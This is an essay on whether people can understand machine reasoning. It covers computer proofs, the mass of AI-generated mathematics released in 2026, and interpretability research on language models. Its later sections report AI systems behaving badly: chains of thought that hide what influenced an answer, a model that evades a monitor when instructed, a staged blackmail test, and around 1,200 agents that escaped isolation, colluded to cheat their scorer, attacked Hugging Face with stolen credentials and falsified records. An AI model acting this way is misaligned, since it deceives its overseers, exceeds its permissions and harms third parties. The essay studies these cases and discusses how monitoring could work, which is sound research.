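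The group manufactured chips and measured their performance, and engineers know the equations that govern the signals. But they don't have an explanation for why each patch is where it is, and there may not be a simple one, because the effect of each patch depends on the others around it. Human designers accept weaker chips partly so that they can think about each part separately. The laptop comparison suggested that a machine might not need to do this, and the program didn't.

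Sengupta also warned that the program sometimes produces designs that don't work, so human designers still have to catch its mistakes. They can do this by simulating and measuring the chip, without understanding the pattern. This works well for a chip because its purpose is narrow and a faulty one does little harm on a test bench.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have argued for half a century about whether a proof that no person can take in is a proof at all. The argument began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer:

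1. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries.
2. This map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a list of more than 1,800. Appel and Haken showed this largely by hand.
3. For each arrangement on the list, a computer showed that if one simplifies that part of the map and colours the smaller map with four colours, one can always extend or adjust the colouring to cover the original.
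4. The smaller map needs only four colours, because it has fewer countries. So the original needs only four too, which contradicts the assumption.

The four steps are easy to follow, but the third took more than 1,000 hours of computing. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could read the proof through and be convinced by it. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying on an experiment with a machine.

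Tymoczko compared this with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom, Simon, is a genius who proves many important theorems. The others check and accept his proofs, but eventually he announces results whose proofs are too long for them to check. They accept these too, and "Simon says" becomes a standard justification. Tymoczko thought the appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians had to trust Simon. A supervisor who accepts a superintelligence's conclusions because it has always been right would be in the Martians' position.

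Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. A longer proof needs better methods of checking, and mathematicians have changed their methods before. Teller seems to be right about certainty. In 2005, Georges Gonthier put the whole four-colour proof through a proof checker, which left very little room for doubt. But the check didn't make it possible for people to take in the proof as a whole.

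Ruelle (2022), in *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, argues that a person may be able to verify a long computer proof step by step, but that this isn't global understanding. He thinks that working memory, which holds about seven objects, forces mathematicians to give short names to structures such as groups and to organise their knowledge around them. These names work like a chess master's chunks. A proof that uses few of them may be valid, but it does little to help a person understand it. Ruelle also quotes the mathematician Pierre Deligne, who wants a proof to ensure that a statement is true and also to help him understand it by relating it to other statements.

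Humans have also written proofs that no one understands as a whole. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills 10,000 to 20,000 pages by Ruelle's estimate. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no human had fully understood it when the company Axiom Math formalised it with AI in November 2026. Axiom reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. So many people can each contribute an understandable part to a proof that no one understands as a whole, and such a proof can be nearly right.

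The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to write the entire proof in a form that proof-checking software could verify.

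In 2016, Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem in eight dimensions with a proof of about 20 pages, built on a single function with exactly the right properties. Within a week, she and four colleagues had extended the idea to 24 dimensions. These two dimensions have exceptionally symmetrical packings, so these results don't show that the three-dimensional problem has a short proof too. But before 2016, a long computer proof might have seemed the only hope for eight dimensions as well.

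### When no short explanation exists

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825.

There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours, a number with 2,356 digits. Heule and colleagues used symmetries and clever choices to cut the problem down to about a trillion cases, and 800 processors worked through them in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. A person reading one 3,000-character page a minute would need about 127,000 years to finish it.

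Nobody knows why the number is 7,825. Somebody may yet find a short argument that the colouring must fail eventually, but it would probably not show that this happens at exactly 7,825. That number may depend on how thousands of particular triples happen to overlap, in which case there would be no shorter explanation.

Mathematicians can prove that some theorems have no short proof. Ruelle connects this with Turing's work on the halting problem. Suppose that, for some computable formula f, every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A computer could then find out whether a statement is provable by checking every string of up to f(n) symbols to see if it is a proof. But Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every statement. So for any computable f, there is a theorem of some length n whose shortest proof has more than f(n) symbols.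 This is true even if f(n) is 10ⁿ, for example.

This limit also applies to a superintelligence that uses the same axioms. It would understand a theorem of this kind no better than a human would, although it could search and check much faster. New axioms can make some proofs far shorter, so a machine that found good ones might have an advantage, but it could then explain those axioms to humans.

The argument doesn't show which theorems have no short proof, and a long search that fails to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Judging by the proofs available in 2015, the eight-dimensional packing problem would have looked hopeless. For a particular result, the best evidence usually comes from people trying to simplify it, and since October 2026 mathematicians have had hundreds of machine results to try this on.

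### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reported that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, counted 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related problems, some of them famous and decades old.

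*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 it reported on. The paper says that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Transformation* gives a lower figure of about a third.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checking tool that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions still held. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700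 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the October results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Many readers could not get far enough to look for mistakes. A mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) calls most of the 722 "unreadable". According to Xie, the manuscripts are hard to read because some run to 170 or even 200 pages, and many use so many parameters and nested limits that a reader has to trace links across many sections to find the main idea.

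These complaints are about the writing, and a badly written proof may still contain an idea that someone can explain well. The solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions is a good test. The question is whether an algorithm exists that can take every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, and tell whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They hoped to extend that result to fractions by using equations about fractions to describe the whole numbers, but nobody could find a suitable description.

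The model's manuscript avoids the need for one. As Xie summarises it, the proof supposes that an algorithm for fractions exists and uses it to build an algorithm for whole numbers:

1. Given an equation, start trying whole numbers one after another, and stop if they solve it.
2. Alongside this search, ask the fraction algorithm one finite batch of questions after another. The manuscript constructs these so that some batch will fail if the equation has no whole-number solution.
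3. One of the two searches must eventually stop, and this gives the answer.

No algorithm exists for whole numbers, so none can exist for fractions either. The difficult part is constructing the questions. The proof is 62 pages long, and Leech and colleagues note that it relies on two more unconfirmed manuscripts from the same release. The proof has no Lean version, so it may be wrong, but people can understand its strategy.

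Xie looked for ideas like this in 38 of the 372 families and found many that combined known methods in new ways, and some that seemed new. He then used a lemma from one manuscript to prove a further theorem about circuits. But an AI system did the initial reading of each family, and Xie did not verify the proofs. A supervisor who had to read a superintelligence's work through another AI's summaries would also depend on that AI being reliable.

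### The result that experts unpacked

The result that people have understood best concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis states that they all lie on the strip's middle line. The model's 199-page paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none in the strip has a real part below 1/8. Previously, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin sliver at each edge of the strip.

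The result limits how far the number of primes below x can differ from the usual prediction. The difference is at most roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would lower this limit to about the square root of x. For x = 10¹⁶, the two limits are roughly 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

On 19 October, thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. The proof also has a Lean version whose statement is only nine lines long, and Leech and colleagues say others have replicated the check. The same month, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) restated the argument and improved the 7/8 bound, with help from another AI model.

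Two weeks is very fast for a 199-page proof of a major theorem, but the paper had advantages that most of the collection lacked. People had edited it for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and its importance attracted many experts. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so those experts already knew most of what it used. Few of the other 371 families are likely to get as much attention, even if their proofs are no harder.

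Mathematicians can also use a result without understanding it. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 result and derives a consequence from it, without examining the proof or its formalisation. This is normal in mathematics and safe as long as the assumption is stated openly. But if many people did it, a large body of work could depend on a proof that few people had read.

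### Can people make these proofs shorter?

*Studying proof data with proof theory* compares OpenAI's Lean proofs with human ones. OpenAI's contain more claims that the proof never needs. But reusing repeated parts would not shorten them much, and in every collection it could halve the length of at most 2.3% of the proofs. So making a long machine proof much shorter would probably take a new idea, not just tidying.

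Mathematicians do find such ideas. The Komlós conjecture concerns vectors, which are arrows with a length and direction, in any number of dimensions. It states that if no vector in a list is longer than 1, one can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of the sum stays within a fixed limit, however many vectors or dimensions there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes the first proof as quite technical, with a lot of machinery. Researchers then found that much of the machinery was needed only for the best possible limit, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof.

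People can sometimes check a machine proof before they see how it relates to known mathematics. *Nonlinear lower-tail large deviations at criticality* includes an AI-generated proof that the paper's human authors call quite simple and could check from the start. Still, they found the sequence of steps unexpected and did not think they had been on the way to discovering it. It took an expert with the right background, the mathematician David Conlon, to show them how to simplify the proof using a known property of a certain structure, and they related the steps to earlier work.

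Even experts can need time to understand a machine's proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a quantum computing result that settled a question Henry Yuen had left open in 2016, when he proved a weaker theorem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen wrote that the proof began where his own paper had stopped and that he presumed it was correct. He still expected to need some time to digest it, and he found the accompanying record of the model's reasoning opaque.

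A mathematician who works through a machine's written proof may also end up understanding a different argument from the one a computer certified. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases, as both a paper and a computer-checked version in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean version did solve the problem, and OpenAI said that its models might have produced two different proofs.

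People can check the largest results much better than they can understand them. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. The written proof was 1,147 pages long. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after confirming that the formal statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

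Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude supplied key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he admitted he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

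Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a letter in which Alpöge says he expects other people to simplify the proof massively, and soon. The 17 million lines are not a strong reason to doubt him, because in September Anthropic's agents needed some 13 million lines to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists have understood and taught since the 1990s.

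## Reading the reasoning of today's language models

As a language model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out a chain of thought, which leaves a record of its reasoning like the one Yuen found opaque. Its developers can also examine the activity inside its neural network. Today's models fall short of Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, so they are only a partial test of whether people could follow one, but they let researchers study a machine's reasoning directly as well as its results.

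People can fail to follow a model's reasoning for three different reasons:

- The reasoning is too large, because it has too many steps or too many parts that a reader must consider together.
- The reasoning is in an unfamiliar form, such as a private shorthand or a list of numbers that nobody has labelled.
- The text misreports the reasoning. It may be short and clear, but the model reached its answer in some other way.

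Only the problem of size matches what calef had in mind. A good dictionary would solve the problem of an unfamiliar form, and an explanation can mislead people even if it is one sentence long.

### Text that leaves things out

In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tested whether models' chains of thought include what influenced their answers. The team asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

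A model can take a professor's word for an answer without writing anything down, so the hint is fairly easy to leave out of its written reasoning. In August 2025, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, used hints that took several steps of working to decode. The models then nearly always wrote out the working, so a reader could see that they had used the hint. The written reasoning seems to be much more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer, which is good news for supervisors because they mostly worry about complicated plans.

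Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found misleading explanations without planting any hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the same question with the two things swapped. Sometimes a model answered "yes" both times and justified each answer with a plausible argument short enough for anyone to follow. GPT-4o mini did this for 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for only 0.04% when it could think before answering.

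### Reasoning that reads as gibberish

In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that people could check. When they rewarded a strong model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them.

The researchers then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. In some rounds the prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and in others for convincing it with wrong ones. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones.

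The honest prover also gained less accuracy than a model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this difference a legibility tax. The problems were simple enough for a schoolchild, so the tax came from how the model wrote rather than how much reasoning it had to do.

Developers have since trained many models mainly by rewarding correct answers, and some have found the same tradeoff between readability and performance. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the reasoning of R1-Zero, a model trained this way, mixed languages and was hard to read. An extra reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's scores. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a different tradeoff. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it uses more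 computing power.

Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in 2025. All except the Claude models sometimes wrote chains of thought that neither people nor other AI systems could understand, then gave a readable answer. This happened more on harder questions. When Jose made a model rely on only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped. But when he had models attempt the same question repeatedly, the less legible attempts were no more likely to be right.

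If gibberish let a model have thoughts that plain language can't express, the gibberish attempts should have done better. Jose's results fit more easily with the idea that gibberish is a by-product of training, which rewards the answer however the reasoning is written. This is mildly encouraging for Friedenbach, because it suggests that the same reasoning could often be written in plain words.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "watchers" and "overshadow" in its reasoning in ways that were difficult to interpret. This case is milder but harder to notice, because someone skimming the text might take these words in their usual sense and mistakenly think they had understood it.

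### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

A supervisor may not need to follow every step of a model's reasoning if she can tell when the model is doing something it shouldn't. Researchers call how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its chain of thought and actions "monitorability". In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-4o caught 95% of a more capable model's attempts to cheat on programming tasks when it could read that model's chain of thought, but only 60% when it had the actions alone.

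A few months later, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that, according to Gizmodo, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Early evidence in 2026 was fairly reassuring. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking*, describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The models could not reliably follow simple instructions about their reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lowercase. A model with so little control over its reasoning text would presumably struggle to hide anything from people who read it.

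GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has much more control over its chain of thought. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that it scored 60.9% on this measure, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that control increased and adds that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that Astra's monitorability had fallen. When researchers instructed the model to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

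The shorter length of Astra's chains of thought probably doesn't fully explain why they are less revealing, since the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It rates Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. But if those flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean either that Astra behaved better or that its chain of thought revealed less. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

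Some of the worry about Astra concerns its use of looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal activity through the same layers several times, so that more of the reasoning can happen before the next word appears. Forkast links this design to less legible reasoning in Astra. The AI safety experts in Fortune (2026) were more cautious. They didn't claim that the design had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend it until models' reasoning steps became completely opaque to people. This could happen if the reasoning moved out of words and into numbers that people would have to learn to read, even if the amount of reasoning stayed the same.

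### Tracing one answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, arrives at particular words. Its individual neurons are hard to interpret because each does many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore built what they call attribution graphs:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the first one's activity using 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognisable concept.
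2. They ran a prompt and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. Wherever the imitation differed from the original, they added an error term, which fills the gap but has no interpretation.
3. They removed everything that had little effect on the output.
4. They read examples of text that activated each remaining feature, gave it a label and grouped similar features together.
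5. They changed the matching activity in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence or worked out the answer. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin worked alongside this route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

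The researchers also found that the model misreported its own reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. A person can easily understand the real method, but could not have learned it from the model's explanation.

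Anthropic estimated that it took people a few hours to understand one of these graphs for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even their successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph explains just one word or part of a word in the output. At three hours per graph, tracing every word of a 3,000-word chain of thought would take 9,000 hours, or four and a half years of full-time work. Most of those words are probably not worth tracing, but researchers would need a way to identify the ones that are.

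In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) made the graphs easier to produce by releasing free software that generates them from publicly available models. But people still have to read them, and here the size limit does seem to matter. The features have labels, so their form is no longer the main difficulty, but the researchers still had to discard most of the graph and merge what was left before a diagram was simple enough to follow. Halford worried about people simplifying a task until it leaves out something important, and a reader of the final diagram can't easily tell whether this has happened.

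### A few dozen silent words

A newer method gives up on tracing every connection and asks only which concepts a model has in mind. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal activity that could lead the model to say a particular word, either at once or much later. They call their tool the Jacobian lens, after the matrix

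J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_layer)

Here h_layer is the list of numbers at some layer of the network, and h_final is the list from which the model chooses its words. The fraction measures how h_final changes when h_layer changes slightly. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the activity's usual effect and not just its effect in one sentence. Multiplying the current h_layer by J and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words.

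The list often contains steps that the model never writes down. For example, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared on the list but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

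Only about 25 of these word patterns are meaningfully active at once, and they never account for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. But when the researchers removed them, the model's performance on problems with several steps dropped to near zero, though it still wrote fluently and recalled facts.

The 25 patterns aren't directly comparable to the four or so chunks in human working memory, because many of the words overlap. When the model counted the characters in a line, its list included "lines", "sentence" and "length", which a person would probably treat as one idea. The list also describes a single point in the text, and the model can look back at everything before it. More usefully, 25 words are few enough to read. This needn't have been so, and it is some of the best evidence that a machine's deliberate reasoning can pass through a channel that people can inspect.

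The lens can also reveal what a chain of thought leaves out. Gurnee and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option it normally rejects. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its internal activity, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option without voicing an objection.

However, a list of words doesn't show how they relate to each other. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared on the list. These words could have been part of a plan, or part of recognising a trap. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared too, and the model never attempted blackmail. To find out how the words affected its behaviour, the researchers had to run a further experiment, in which they suppressed the words about fakery. The model then sometimes attempted blackmail. The list alone had left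 the researchers in a similar position to Oberauer's volunteers, who could remember the words on a list but lost track of how they were arranged.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It gives mostly noise in the first third of the network, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. Matching concepts to words works fairly well for a model that learned from human writing. But the concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero had no names, so a lens of this kind could not label them.

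### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on computer security problems. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to work out what had happened.

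The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the average transcript was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one. They would need 195,000 hours, or nearly 100 years of full-time work, just to read them all.

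So they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. AI agents, often with large teams of sub-agents under them, searched for patterns and picked out a few passages for the humans to read. The humans then tried to trace important messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI and produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis that was itself often hard to understand.

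The investigation still explained a lot. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete properly, and they worked together to cheat the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. They also believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. On this point, the reviewers understood the situation better than the agents had. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which usually made their motives plain.

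The agents' messages were less clear, written in strings of abbreviations and joined-up words. Other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were copies of similar models working on similar tasks. The reviewers first thought that one common term, PHASEONE, meant a stage of the project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. The confusion came from how the messages were written, and the reviewers resolved it once they had more context.

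The reviewers also didn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or why some agents had thought that Hugging Face might be running the programs they were supposed to attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the examples the reviewers found were small and obvious tests, but the reviewers couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

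The main obstacle was size, mostly the length of the material, which more readers could have divided among themselves. But the reviewers also found short passages hard to interpret without reading much of the surrounding material, because what one agent did often depended on what others had posted. This problem is closer to the interdependence that worried calef, and adding readers helps much less with it.

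The timing also supports calef. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by that afternoon the agents were running their own programs there. The outside reviewers arrived on 29 July and published their account on 26 August. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. People can stop an attack without fully understanding it, and Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. But anyone who waited to understand the agents before deciding what to do would have acted far too late.

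### Letting models read for us

Using models to read other models gets around part of the size limit. METR's reviewers thought a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. People received a few passages and summaries they could hold in mind, rather than billions of words.

But the reviewers had to trust whatever chose the passages. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of these mistakes. They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about.

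In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers asked a second analysis agent to look again, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated how bad the behaviour was. Two copies of the same model probably share many of their mistakes, as Ought's judges did.

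GPT-5.6 Sol was also a strange choice for this analysis, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it. The reviewers saw no sign that it lied, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The investigation was most trustworthy where people could check a result without relying on a model's judgement. For example, the reviewers took 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

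Random checks have the same weakness here as in a long argument. They would quickly reveal the agents' interest in tampering with transcripts, which at least 20% of them clearly showed, but would probably miss crucial evidence that appeared in only one transcript.

Supervisors could test an AI reader by planting misbehaviour in the transcripts and checking how much of it the reader reports. This would catch a careless reader, but a dishonest one might recognise the planted examples, as Sonnet 4.5 recognised the staged emails, and report only those. The planted examples would also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people had already thought of.

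Supervisors can also use a less capable model as the reader, since its own intentions are less of a worry. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o read a stronger model's reasoning, which worked because that reasoning was in fairly plain English. Jose found that other AI systems also struggled with the illegible chains of thought. If models' reasoning moves further from ordinary language, supervisors may need readers that are more like the models they are reading, and they would have less reason to trust those readers.
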